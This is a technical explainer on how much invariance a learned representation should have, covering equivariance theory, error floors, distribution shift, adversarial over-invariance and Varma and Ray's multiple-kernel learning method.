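# How much invariance a learned representation should have, and whether the amount can be learned for each task

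## What invariance is and why more is not always better

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a system computes from an input and passes to its classifier, the component that assigns the input to a class. For a photograph, the list might hold the brightness of every pixel, a count of the edges running in each direction, or the output of one layer of a neural network. Older computer vision papers call a hand-designed representation a "descriptor". Part of designing a representation is deciding what to leave out. A system that sorts leaves by species does not need the angle at which each leaf lay under the camera. A representation that stays the same when the leaf turns is invariant to rotation, and the classifier does not have to learn every angle separately. But the classifier cannot use information that the representation discards, and sometimes it needs that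 information to tell two classes apart.

In *Learning The Discriminative Power-Invariance Trade-Off* (2007), Varma and Ray argued that descriptors differ mainly in how they balance discriminative power and invariance. They thought no single balance could suit every task, so they proposed learning it from each task's training data.

### Transformations and what they do to a representation

A transformation g turns an input x into another input, gx. For a picture, g could be rotating it by 90 degrees, mirroring it, enlarging it by a tenth or shifting its colours towards red. A function f is invariant to g when f(gx) = f(x) for every x. The average brightness of a photograph is invariant to mirroring because mirroring moves the pixels without changing their values.

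*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) defines invariance for a group, which is a set of transformations that contains every combination of its members and the reverse of each. The function f must satisfy the equation for all of them. The four quarter turns form a group, and so do the rotations through all angles. If a function ignored a one-degree turn exactly, for every image, it would also ignore a two-degree turn, because that is just two one-degree turns in a row, and so on up to 180 degrees. Limited-range invariance, meaning invariance to a transformation only up to some size, such as rotations of at most 45 degrees, therefore cannot be exact for every image. Either the representation changes slightly with each degree, or the range is measured from a reference position, such as an upright digit.

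Equivariance is a looser property than invariance. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) call a representation φ equivariant to a transformation g when φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x) for every image x, where the map M depends on g but not on x. Their example is the histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed representation that divides an image into cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. Flipping the image left to right rearranges the histogram's entries without changing their values. Cells on the left swap with cells on the right, and within each cell the entries for mirrored directions swap.

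Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which M does nothing. Writers still contrast the two terms because equivariance, in the sense that excludes invariance, lets one recover from the output which transformation took place (*Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation*, 2025). A later stage can then use the angle or drop it.

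Discriminative power is how well a representation separates inputs of different classes. A colour histogram separates photographs of ripe tomatoes from photographs of green ones but does badly at separating ripe tomatoes from red balls. Discriminative power therefore depends on both the representation and the classes, whereas one can check invariance without knowing the classes. Lenc and Vedaldi report a general belief that a good representation combines invariance with discriminability, but they call that description "rather vague" because it is often unclear which invariances a representation has.

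Neural networks can be invariant or equivariant to different degrees. *SEIS* (2026) scored the layers of trained image networks and found that equivariance falls and invariance rises with depth. Augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the inputs with their labels kept, raised both. In one network that labels the regions of an image, it raised the invariance score at the bottleneck from about 0.09 to about 0.18.

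### From raw pixels to a constant

Varma and Ray place descriptors along a spectrum from raw image patches to a constant, which is a descriptor that returns the same number for every image. A system compares raw patches pixel by pixel, using Euclidean distance. Nearly every visible difference affects that distance, so patches discriminate very well, but they have almost no invariance. If a picture of a picket fence shifts sideways by the width of one picket, most of its pixels change and it ends up far from the original. The constant is invariant to every transformation, but a classifier that receives it can do no better than always predict the most common class.

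They illustrate the cases in between with digits. A fully rotation-invariant descriptor cannot separate a 6 from a 9, because half a turn makes one into the other. It is therefore unsuitable for classifying all ten digits. But full rotation invariance helps if the task is only to tell 4s from 9s and the digits may lie at any angle. No rotation turns a 4 into a 9, and one training example serves for all of its rotated copies.

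Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, measured how much accuracy a network loses when it treats an upside-down 6 and a 9 as the same digit. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with one whose output is invariant to quarter turns and mirror flips. On printed digits, the invariant network's accuracy was lower for 6 (63.08%, against 94.93% for the ordinary network) and for 9 (76.17% against 96.13%). The same invariance raised accuracy for 8, which looks the same upside down, from 93.65% to 95.88%. The losses were much smaller on handwritten digits (97.99% to 93.71% for 6), and they suggest this is probably because a handwritten 9 is not simply an upside-down 6. A network that treats two classes as identical also has an error floor, a minimum error that more training cannot reduce.

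Too little invariance also hurts accuracy. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) describes tests on photographs of house numbers. Some of the runs leave out 6 and 9 because the two are usually indistinguishable once digits can be rotated. Even without them, rotating the remaining digits to arbitrary angles raised a conventional network's error from 2.09% to 5.39%.

Handwritten 4s and 9s are easy to confuse at any angle, and a descriptor that discards detail in order to ignore rotation has less information left to separate them. Varma and Ray argue that if the training set shows both digits at many orientations, a more discriminative and less invariant descriptor becomes the better choice again. Even a system that only looks up the most similar training image would do well, because it would match a new 4 to a training 4 at nearly the same angle, so the descriptor itself would not need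 to ignore rotation. A descriptor that is optimal for a task with one size of training set may therefore not be optimal for the same task with another.

A second source of variation makes the right level of invariance harder to guess. If some of the rotated digits also differ in scale just enough to cause confusion, Varma and Ray warn that switching to a descriptor that ignores both rotation and scale, or one that also ignores stretching and shearing, may make classification worse, because each added invariance reduces discriminative power.

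They offered the digits as a thought experiment. Later work on neural networks supports the point about training data, with qualifications. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) found on a simulation of colliding rigid bodies that built-in equivariance lets a model learn from less data, but that ordinary models trained with augmentation can close this gap if they make enough passes over the data. The equivariant models still did better at every compute budget tested. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports that networks come closer to rotation equivariance as the number of training samples grows, even without augmentation. But in *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (2022), ordinary networks caught up with equivariant ones only on classification. Much larger training sets did not help them on segmentation,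 where every pixel needs a label and the output must therefore turn with the image.

A model that learns an invariance or equivariance through augmentation may not keep it on inputs far from the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that the vision models it tested were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that the gap widened on images from a different distribution.

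### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning distinguishes three kinds. Here, x is the input and y is its label.

- Under covariate shift the inputs change, while the label that belongs to any given input does not. A system learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs and then receives cartoons.
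- Under label shift the classes change in frequency, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms stay the same.
- Under concept shift the relation of input to label changes, so that the same x calls for a different y. The names that Americans give to soft drinks vary by region in this way.

Papers name these shifts inconsistently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "conditional shift" as another term for concept shift, while *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reserves it for a change in how the inputs look within each class. The latter also ranks the kinds of shift by difficulty. Existing methods can often partly handle changes in the inputs or in the class frequencies, because some part of the process that generated the data stays fixed. When the relation between input and label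 changes, standard adaptation methods offer no guarantees. Without any assumption about what stays fixed, the problem has no solution. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The images look the same as before, so inspecting unlabelled images could not reveal the change.

The digits show how one physical change can produce different kinds of shift. Suppose a scanner that has always taken pages upright begins to take them upside down. For a system that separates 4 from 9, this is covariate shift, because the system now receives shapes it has never seen. Rotation invariance would have prepared it for them. For a system that reads all ten digits, this is concept shift, because a shape that used to mean 9 now means 6, and rotation invariance cannot fix that. Rotation invariance also doesn't help with label shift, in which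 the angles have not changed.

The scanner is also an easy case because the engineer knows the transformation. The engineer can rotate an image, keep its label, and check whether the representation changed. Many shifts in practice have no such rule. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a system trained on coughs recorded in hospitals and then used by the public through their phone microphones. The hospital and the phone are two environments. An environment (many papers say "domain") is one source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a camera or a year. No formula turns a hospital recording into a phone recording of the same cough. The engineer has samples from one environment and perhaps from the other, where labels are often missing, and has to infer from these samples what changed.

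Environments can also coincide with the classes. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that developed a blood test for a disease that affects older men and used students as healthy controls. The two groups would have been easy to tell apart by factors unrelated to the disease, such as age, diet and hormone levels. A representation that ignored every difference between the groups would also have ignored the disease.

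### Kernels, support vector machines and ordinary training

A kernel is a function K(x, z) that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is K(x, z) = exp(−γ · distance), where the distance is between the inputs' representations and the positive constant γ sets how quickly the score falls as that distance grows. Two inputs with the same representation score 1, and two with very different representations score close to 0. The kernel therefore inherits any invariance the representation has. If rotating an image doesn't change its representation, the image and its rotated copy are at distance 0 and score 1.

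To classify a new input, a kernel method compares it with the training examples. Each example contributes its similarity score multiplied by a weight, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, and the sign of the total (after adding a constant) gives the class. A support vector machine finds the weights by choosing, from the boundaries that could separate the two classes, the one with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Only examples on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge receive a non-zero weight, and these are the support vectors. Since real classes overlap, the method allows some examples to violate the margin but penalizes them, and a constant, C, sets the size of the penalty. The kernel is fixed in advance, so choosing it also fixes the invariance, unless a method such as Varma and Ray's fits a mixture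 of kernels along with the classifier.

Neural networks mostly learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function scores how bad each prediction is, and training adjusts the network to reduce the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the pooled training examples from all environments. This average contains no term for invariance, so ERM favours any feature that lowers it. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector learned that texture. It worked very well on new images from the engine but failed in a real car.

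Minimising the average training loss is justified because that average approximates the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. Any method that fits the amount of invariance to the training data relies on the same approximation, whether it weights kernels or trains a network. So whether a system can learn an amount of invariance for each task is a separate question from how much its representation should have. If all the training digits are upright, for example, rotation invariance removes some discriminative power and brings no benefit on those digits, so a method evaluated on them will tend to select little of it. That amount suits upright digits but is too low for images from a camera that hangs at an angle.

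Data that drift over time provide indirect evidence that the two answers can differ in practice. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of network on data up to a cutoff date and tested them on later periods, using school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and the abstracts of scientific papers. Models that exploited localised, highly discriminative features were the most accurate on the training period and degraded fastest afterwards. Frozen pretrained networks, whose features are coarser, started with lower accuracy and declined more slowly. The comparison shows that ranking models by their accuracy on the training period can favour the ones that lose the most later, but it does not isolate the effect of invariance, since the pretrained networks had also seen far more data of other kinds.

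## Deciding which input changes the label can ignore

A designer choosing the amount of invariance can start by listing the ways inputs may change, such as rotation, mirroring, scaling, different lighting or a different microphone. For each change, the designer can then ask whether it preserves the label, whether it occurs in the training data, and whether it will occur in use.

| Preserves the label? | Varies in training? | Will vary in use? | Decision |
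|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Impose the invariance if examples are few; with many, a flexible model can learn it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Impose it or augment, because the training data cannot teach it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Optional: it helps the model learn from varied examples but brings nothing in use |
| Yes | No | No | Leave it out unless a test shows a gain |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Leave it out, because it creates an error floor |
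| No | No | Yes | Leave it out and collect labelled examples of the new versions |
| No | No | No | Leave it out |

The training labels can show whether a change to the input preserves the class only if that change occurs in the training data. Otherwise, the engineer needs knowledge of the subject to decide. Suppose a team trains a detector for left-turn signs on photographs that happen to include no right-turn signs. Ignoring mirror flips would cause no errors on those photographs, but on the road the detector would also accept right-turn signs, because they are mirror images of left-turn signs. The training data also can't show what will vary in use, so someone has to find out how the cameras will be mounted or which hospitals will be added later.

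Invariance need not be all or nothing. A 6 turned by 20 degrees is still a 6, but half a turn makes it a 9, so the engineer may want invariance only up to some angle. Some methods learn that limit from data. The limit can also depend on the class, since an 8 is still an 8 after half a turn. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) studied which transformations account for the differences between photographs of the same class in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. These were mostly changes of appearance, such as brightness and colour, and they differed from class to class, whereas standard augmentation applies the same transformations to every class.

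### The error floor

Take an input x and collect all its transformed versions. This set is the orbit of x, written Gx, where G is the group of transformations. An invariant classifier must give the whole orbit one answer. Its best choice is the majority label, the label that covers the most probability within the orbit, and it then errs on every version with a different label. Wang and colleagues call the probability of those versions the total dissent:

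k(Gx) = the minimum, over all labels y, of the probability of the versions of x whose true label is not y.

The sum of k over all orbits (an integral for a continuous group) is the error floor, the lowest error that any classifier with this invariance can reach. A sufficiently flexible invariant classifier can reach it. In one of the paper's examples, the transformation swaps four possible inputs in pairs. The members of one pair have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, while the members of the other pair share a label. At best, the classifier misclassifies only the less probable member of the first pair, so the floor is 0.3.

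If ten digits are equally frequent and a 9 is exactly a rotated 6, each 6 shares an orbit with a 9, and the classifier is wrong on half of these two digits whichever label it assigns. Since 6s and 9s make up 20% of the data, the error floor is 10%, provided rotation never turns any of the other eight digits into a different one. With unequal frequencies, the floor equals the frequency of the rarer of the two digits. If 15% of the digits are 6s and 5% are 9s, the best invariant classifier labels both as "6" and errs on 5% of the data. If the two frequencies later swap, which is a label shift, the same classifier errs on 15%.

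The 10% error floor applies to the earlier experiment with printed digits, in which a network ignored quarter turns and mirror flips. Its accuracy should not have exceeded 90%, but it reached 92.5%, compared with 96.62% for the ordinary network. Wang and colleagues suspect that in some fonts a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6. On handwritten digits, the invariant network also lost accuracy on digits that rotation alone would not confuse. Accuracy fell from 98.62% to 91.84% on 2 and from 98.47% to 95.04% on 5, because a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5. It fell less on 4 and 7, which resemble each other after a quarter turn followed by a flip. An engineer choosing a group therefore has to check whether every combination of its transformations preserves the label.

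When the output is a number, the lowest mean squared error an invariant model can reach is the variance of the correct answers within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. For example, a road scene might call for steering 10 degrees to the left, while its mirror image, equally common, calls for 10 degrees to the right. A model that ignores mirroring must give the same answer for both, so it does best by steering straight ahead and is 10 degrees off every time. An equivariant model, whose steering flips when the scene flips, avoids this error.

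Equivariance also puts a lower bound on error when the task does not flip with the scene. Wang and colleagues built a simulated robot that mirrored its actions whenever its view was mirrored. Its task was either to stack a triangle on a cube, which works equally well in mirror image, or to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, which does not. If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking tasks, the robot's success rate can in theory be at most 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured rate followed this limit closely as they varied c, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

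Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their results is that calculating the floor requires knowing how probable the different versions of an input are. They also assume these probabilities are the same in training and in use.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

The theory classifies each pair of an input x and a transformation g by the transformed input, gx. The model has correct equivariance at that pair if gx can occur in the data and its true label is the one that the model's symmetry implies. It has incorrect equivariance if gx can occur but has a different label, and extrinsic equivariance if gx never occurs. In a dataset of upright digits, rotation by 180 degrees is correct for a 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, because the data contain no upside-down 4s. One model can have all three types, and only the incorrect pairs add to the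 error floor.

According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, an incorrect symmetry always harms learning but an extrinsic one may help it. Wang and colleagues later showed that an extrinsic symmetry can also do harm. They place four points in space so that the sign of the third coordinate separates the two classes, which makes the task easy for a linear classifier. If the classifier has to ignore that sign, it has only the first two coordinates, where the points form a square whose diagonally opposite corners share a class. No straight line separates those classes, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four points right. A more flexible classifier could still separate them, so the invariance makes the task harder but doesn't create an error floor.

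The harm was large in a variant of the sorting task where the left and right halves of the robot's workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. The mirroring network could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) applies the same three types to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An invariant classifier has to give every version of an input the same label and the same confidence. If 6s and 9s are equally common and the classifier cannot distinguish them, its confidence should be 50% for both.

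A transformation's type depends on which inputs occur, so it can change when the inputs shift. Rotating a 4 by 180 degrees is extrinsic while a scanner takes every page upright, but becomes correct once some pages arrive upside down. Mirroring a left-turn sign is extrinsic when the training photographs contain no right-turn signs, but becomes incorrect when the detector is used on roads that have them. The training data lack the transformed input in both cases, so they can't show whether the transformation will become correct or incorrect. An engineer who expects a shift should therefore classify transformations by the inputs expected in use.

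### What a correct invariance saves

Averaging any model's predictions over all transformed versions of the input makes the model invariant. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, use this averaging to split a model into an invariant part and a remainder that averages to zero over the transformed versions of each input. They assume that the true function is invariant and that the transformations leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. Under those assumptions, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new data by exactly the mean square of the remainder, so any sensitivity to the transformations only adds error.

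For linear regression they calculate how large the saving is. Suppose a model has d inputs, each with its own weight, and fits the weights by least squares to n examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². If n is greater than d + 1 and the inputs follow a normal distribution with independent, equally variable components, the expected saving is

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of dimensions that the invariance removes from the space of possible weights. If the order of the inputs must not matter, all the weights have to be equal. One free weight remains out of d, so dim A = d − 1. If only the sign of the first input must not matter, its weight has to be zero, and dim A = 1.

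With d = 10, σ² = 1 and 31 examples, ignoring the order lowers the error by 0.45 and ignoring the sign lowers it by 0.05. With 211 examples, the reductions shrink to 0.045 and 0.005. They come from lower variance. Label noise makes the fitted weights vary from one training set to the next, and the invariance removes directions in which they could vary. With more examples, the noise affects the weights less, so the invariance helps less. When there are clearly fewer examples than weights, the invariance helps even if the labels contain no noise.

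Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, measure the gain from invariance in training examples. They study kernel ridge regression, which builds a smooth function out of kernels and penalises complexity. If the true function is invariant to a finite group, using that invariance has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group. For the four quarter turns, this is equivalent to a training set four times as large. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) adds that the gain reaches the full size of the group only in the limit of large samples.

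A continuous group can also lower the dimension of the problem. For example, if a quantity on the surface of a globe depends only on latitude, a model that ignores rotation about the axis has to learn a function of one dimension instead of two. Tahmasebi and Jegelka show that the error falls in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where n is the number of examples, d is the dimension that remains, and s measures how smooth the function is. For s = 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples in two dimensions and about 18 times as many in one. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions.

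### When the symmetry only nearly holds

These savings assume that the true function is exactly invariant, which real data rarely satisfy. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, treat the case where the symmetry is imperfect. They measure how far a function f is from a symmetry by

ee(f, g) = the largest difference, over all inputs and labels, that applying g makes to f,

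where f is the loss of the model's prediction. Then they set a tolerance ε and ask which transformations stay within it. If all of them do, the model is approximately equivariant. If only some do, it is partially equivariant. Limited-range invariance belongs to the partial case, since small rotations may stay within the tolerance while large ones exceed it. With a tolerance of zero, the transformations that pass always form a group. With a positive tolerance they usually do not, because small differences can add up when one transformation follows another.

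Petrache and Trivedi prove that respecting a symmetry of the task tightens the bound on the gap between training error and expected error, even when the symmetry is only partial or approximate. They also compare the model's departure from symmetry with that of the data and derive conditions under which the model does best. Their results support the common intuition that the model's departure from symmetry should match the data's.

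Suppose we change the regression example so that the sign of the first input affects the answer slightly, through a true weight of 0.1, and each input has variance 1. A model that ignores the sign sets this weight to zero, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its squared error however many examples it has. An unconstrained model has to estimate the weight, which adds an expected error of 1/(n − 11) with ten inputs and noise of variance 1. The false invariance therefore lowers the expected error when there are fewer than 111 examples and raises it when there are more. This is consistent with Varma and Ray's argument that the best descriptor depends on the size of the training set.

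### Local image features with too much invariance

Shortly before Varma and Ray's paper, Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues (2007), in *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories*, compared three levels of invariance in one image-recognition system. The system found distinctive spots, such as corners and blobs, described the patch around each one, and passed a summary of the patches to a support vector machine. At the lowest level, it adjusted each patch for size only. At the middle level, it also rotated each patch so that its main direction of brightness change was always the same. At the highest level, affine invariance, it undid stretching and shearing too. The table gives the results in per cent for corners and blobs together.

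| Dataset | Size | Size and rotation | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIUCTex (textures) | 92.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| KTH-TIPS (textures) | 94.4 | 92.7 | 90.0 |
| Brodatz (textures) | 94.4 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Xerox7 (objects) | 94.7 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Graz (bikes) | 91.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| PASCAL (cars) | 92.4 | 89.0 | 88.7 |

The lowest level of invariance did best on five of the six datasets, though some of the differences are small, and those on Graz are well within the variation between random splits of the data. Zhang and colleagues explain that these five datasets contain almost no rotated images. No car in Xerox7 is upside down, and no face is turned by more than 45 degrees. In UIUCTex, textures appear at arbitrary angles, and rotation invariance added almost six points. Affine invariance brought no further gain even there, although the photographs vary strongly in viewpoint.

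They suggest that the losses may occur because adjusting a patch discards information that separates the classes, or because the more invariant detectors are less stable to compute. A second comparison in the same study supports the first explanation. SIFT, a standard descriptor, records the directions of brightness change on a four-by-four grid within the patch. RIFT, its rotation-invariant counterpart, pools them over concentric rings, so it does not record where on the ring each one was. On KTH-TIPS, RIFT reached 86.7% and SIFT 94.4%. RIFT also uses fewer numbers than SIFT, 32 rather than 128, but increasing it to 128 did not help.

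Zhang and colleagues advise designers to use no more invariance than the application requires. However, the test images in this comparison came from the same collections as the training images. The results therefore support leaving out an invariance that neither training nor use requires, but they don't show what happens when rotated cars appear later. Zhang and colleagues also found that combining several detectors and descriptors usually beat the best single one, even though they simply added up the distances that each produced.

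Neural networks trained without any explicit choice of invariance depend on the collection in a similar way. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks on ImageNet by measuring how far a transformation moved an image's representation, relative to the distance between the representations of two random images. Training made the networks more invariant to shifts of position and changes of appearance, but less invariant to rotation and shearing. The invariances that increased matched the variation in the photographs. The data had more influence than the network's design or the augmentation. A network trained this way may therefore lack an invariance it needs in use if training did not require it.

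Augmentation can add invariance, but the amount has to suit the task. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the range of crop sizes fixed and varied how often the training crops were small or large. Accuracy was 70.17% at the best setting and 63.74% at the worst, about the same as with no augmentation (63.49%). They attribute this to a trade-off. Varying the size of objects in training teaches the network to ignore size, but it helps less if their typical size differs from that in the test.

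### Excessive invariance and adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier fail. In the best-known kind, an alteration too small to matter to a person changes the classifier's answer. The usual defence is to train the classifier to give the same answer to every input within a distance ε of a training image. This invariance has a limited range, but it covers every pixel change within that distance, and nobody has checked that each one preserves the label.

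Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study the opposite failure, in which a change to the input alters the true label but not the classifier's prediction. They build on Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), who described such inputs as a sign of excessive invariance and looked for changes of any size that left an intermediate layer's output the same. Tramèr and colleagues instead limit the size of the change to ε and look at the final prediction. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant model still classifies it as a 3.

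The conflict arises because distance in pixels does not match the differences people see. A given 3 may be closer to a 5 than to some other 3s. If ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class, the model may still misclassify a distant 3. If ε is larger, the model has to treat the nearby 5 as a 3. A distance measure that placed every image closer to its own class than to any other would avoid the conflict, but it would also make perfect classification possible by looking up the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself.

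The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for the closest image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it, changing each pixel by at most ε. People then labelled the altered images. With ε set to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they put 37% of the program's images in a different class from the original. When the researchers altered the images by hand, the figure was 88%.

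One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the altered images, its labels matched people's in 60% of cases when the program had made the changes and in 12% when the researchers had, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The guarantee held, but the changes had often made the original label wrong. Across the models the researchers tested, the labels from those more robust to small changes differed from people's more often, and even models built for changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones.

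Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits because recognizing them was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at the time. They expect the same conflict on other tasks once models for those tasks become robust enough. They also argue that augmentation may reduce both kinds of failure.

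## Learning a mix of invariant and non-invariant kernels

Ideally, a descriptor would have one adjustable number that sets its invariance anywhere from none to full, so that it could be fitted to a task. Varma and Ray point out that most descriptors have no such number. Their method therefore combines several descriptors, each with a different fixed invariance, and learns from the training data how much each should contribute.

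Earlier systems also combined descriptors, but they did not learn the combination while training the classifier. Some, such as Zhang and colleagues' system, gave every descriptor the same weight. Others tried many combinations of weights and kept the one that did best on a validation set (labelled examples held back from training). Varma and Ray learn the weights and the classifier together, an approach called multiple-kernel learning (MKL).

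### From descriptors to one kernel

For their texture experiment, Varma and Ray derived several descriptors from the same image patches by applying a bank of small filters, each of which responds to a pattern with a particular direction and size. The full list of responses has no built-in invariance. Keeping only the largest response over all directions makes the descriptor invariant to rotation, because after the image is rotated a different filter gives the largest response, but its value is about the same. The descriptor therefore no longer records the pattern's direction. Similarly, keeping the largest response over all sizes gives scale invariance, and keeping the largest over all directions and sizes gives invariance to rotation and scaling together, which they call similarity invariance.

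Each descriptor k comes with a distance f_k(x, z) between two images, and the method turns this distance into a kernel:

K_k(x, z) = exp(−γ_k f_k(x, z)).

The distances may be in quite different units, but every kernel runs from 0 to 1. Each descriptor has its own constant γ_k, which scales its distances. In *On Feature Combination for Multiclass Object Classification*, Gehler and Nowozin divide each distance by its average over pairs of images, so a pair at the average distance scores exp(−1), or about 0.37, for every descriptor.

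The combined kernel is the weighted sum

K(x, z) = Σ_k d_k K_k(x, z), with every d_k ≥ 0.

The weights d_k express the balance between invariance and discriminative power. One can see their effect by treating each kernel as the dot product of two feature vectors, φ_k(x) and φ_k(z), which the computer never has to write out. Adding kernels then amounts to joining their feature vectors end to end, as Varma and Babu (2009), in *More Generality in Efficient Multiple Kernel Learning*, describe. Since every image has similarity 1 to itself, the squared distance between two images in the joined space is

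2 Σ_k d_k (1 − K_k(x, z)).

Suppose a rotation-invariant kernel gives an image and its rotated copy a similarity of 1, while a non-invariant kernel gives them 0.1. If the two kernels have weights 0.9 and 0.1, the squared distance between the images under the combined kernel is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, out of a possible 2. With equal weights of 0.5, it is 0.9. The combined kernel is therefore only partly invariant to rotation, and how much depends on the weights. How similarity falls with the angle depends on the base descriptors and on γ_k, so the weights do not set an angle up to which the classifier ignores rotation.

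For 4s and 9s that vary in both angle and size, Varma and Ray suggest combining a rotation-invariant descriptor that still varies with size and a scale-invariant one that still varies with rotation. A digit and its rotated copy would then lie a small distance apart, but the 4s would also lie further from the 9s.

### The training problem

The method extends the training problem of an ordinary support vector machine. Let y_i be +1 or −1 depending on the class of training image x_i, let φ(x_i) be its joined feature vector, and let the classifier be the sign of v·φ(x) + v₀. Training chooses v, v₀, the kernel weights d and the margin violations ξ so as to minimise

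½ v·v + C Σ_i ξ_i + Σ_k σ_k d_k

subject to

y_i (v·φ(x_i) + v₀) ≥ 1 − ξ_i, ξ_i ≥ 0, d_k ≥ 0, and Ad ≥ p.

The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary support vector machine. Minimising ½ v·v widens the margin, and C sets the penalty on the violations ξ_i. The added term, Σ_k σ_k d_k, penalises the kernel weights.

Without this penalty, the weights would grow without limit. Multiplying all of them by four doubles the length of every feature vector, so a vector v half as long satisfies the same constraints. This reduces ½ v·v to a quarter of its value, even though the classifier gives the same answers.

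*SimpleMKL* (Rakotomamonjy, Bach and colleagues, 2008) instead keeps the weights finite by requiring them to add up to 1. Varma and Ray considered this requirement but preferred the penalty because it allows more combinations. The choice seems to matter little when C is large, since Gehler and Nowozin found that the two versions then gave exactly the same solution in their experiments.

The penalty also makes the solution sparse, meaning that most weights are exactly zero. Because it is linear, lowering a weight from 0.1 to 0 reduces the penalty as much as lowering it from 1.1 to 1. A penalty on the squares of the weights would change very little near zero, so it would tend to leave many small weights in place. Varma and Ray wanted the smallest set of invariances that suffices for the task. Sparsity also reduces overfitting when there are many base kernels to choose from, since only a few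 end up in the classifier.

A user can add knowledge about the task through the constants σ_k and the constraint Ad ≥ p. A lower σ_k reduces the penalty on the weight of kernel k. In their patent on the method, *Learning Tradeoffs Between Discriminative Power and Invariance of Classifiers* (2011), Varma and Ray describe these constants as preference weights that a user specifies. The constraint can express any set of linear conditions on the kernel weights, for example that rotation invariance must have a weight of at least 0.5, or that texture must count for at least as much as colour. An engineer who expects rotated images but has none in the training set could use such a condition to keep rotation invariance in the mix. In most of their experiments, however, Varma and Ray assumed no prior knowledge. They gave every kernel the same σ, left out the constraint and fixed C at 1000.

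### Alternating between the classifier and the weights

General-purpose optimisation software can solve this problem directly if it is small. For problems with hundreds of kernels, Varma and Ray separate the kernel weights from the rest. Let T(d) be the lowest value that the objective can reach for given kernel weights d. For fixed d, finding this value is an ordinary support vector machine problem with the kernel K, and its solution gives a support weight α_i for every training image. The same value can be written as a maximum over these support weights:

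T(d) = max over α of [Σ_i α_i + Σ_k σ_k d_k − ½ Σ_k d_k α′YK_kYα],

where each α_i lies between 0 and C and the two classes have the same total support weight. Here K_k stands for the table of similarities between all pairs of training images, Y is a matrix with the labels y_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the prime turns the column of support weights into a row.

The gradient, which is the rate at which T changes when the weight of one kernel increases, is

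∂T/∂d_k = σ_k − ½ α′YK_kYα.

The term σ_k is the extra penalty for each unit of weight. The other term is half of a sum over all pairs of training images:

α′YK_kYα = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j K_k(x_i, x_j).

The similarity between two images adds to the sum if they belong to the same class, because y_i y_j is then +1, and reduces it if they belong to different classes, because y_i y_j is then −1. Only support vectors contribute, since α is zero for all other images. The sum is therefore large for a kernel that assigns high similarity to support vectors of the same class and low similarity to those of different classes. If half the sum exceeds σ_k, the gradient is negative and raising d_k improves the objective. If half the sum is less than σ_k, the kernel's penalty exceeds its contribution and its weight d_k should fall.

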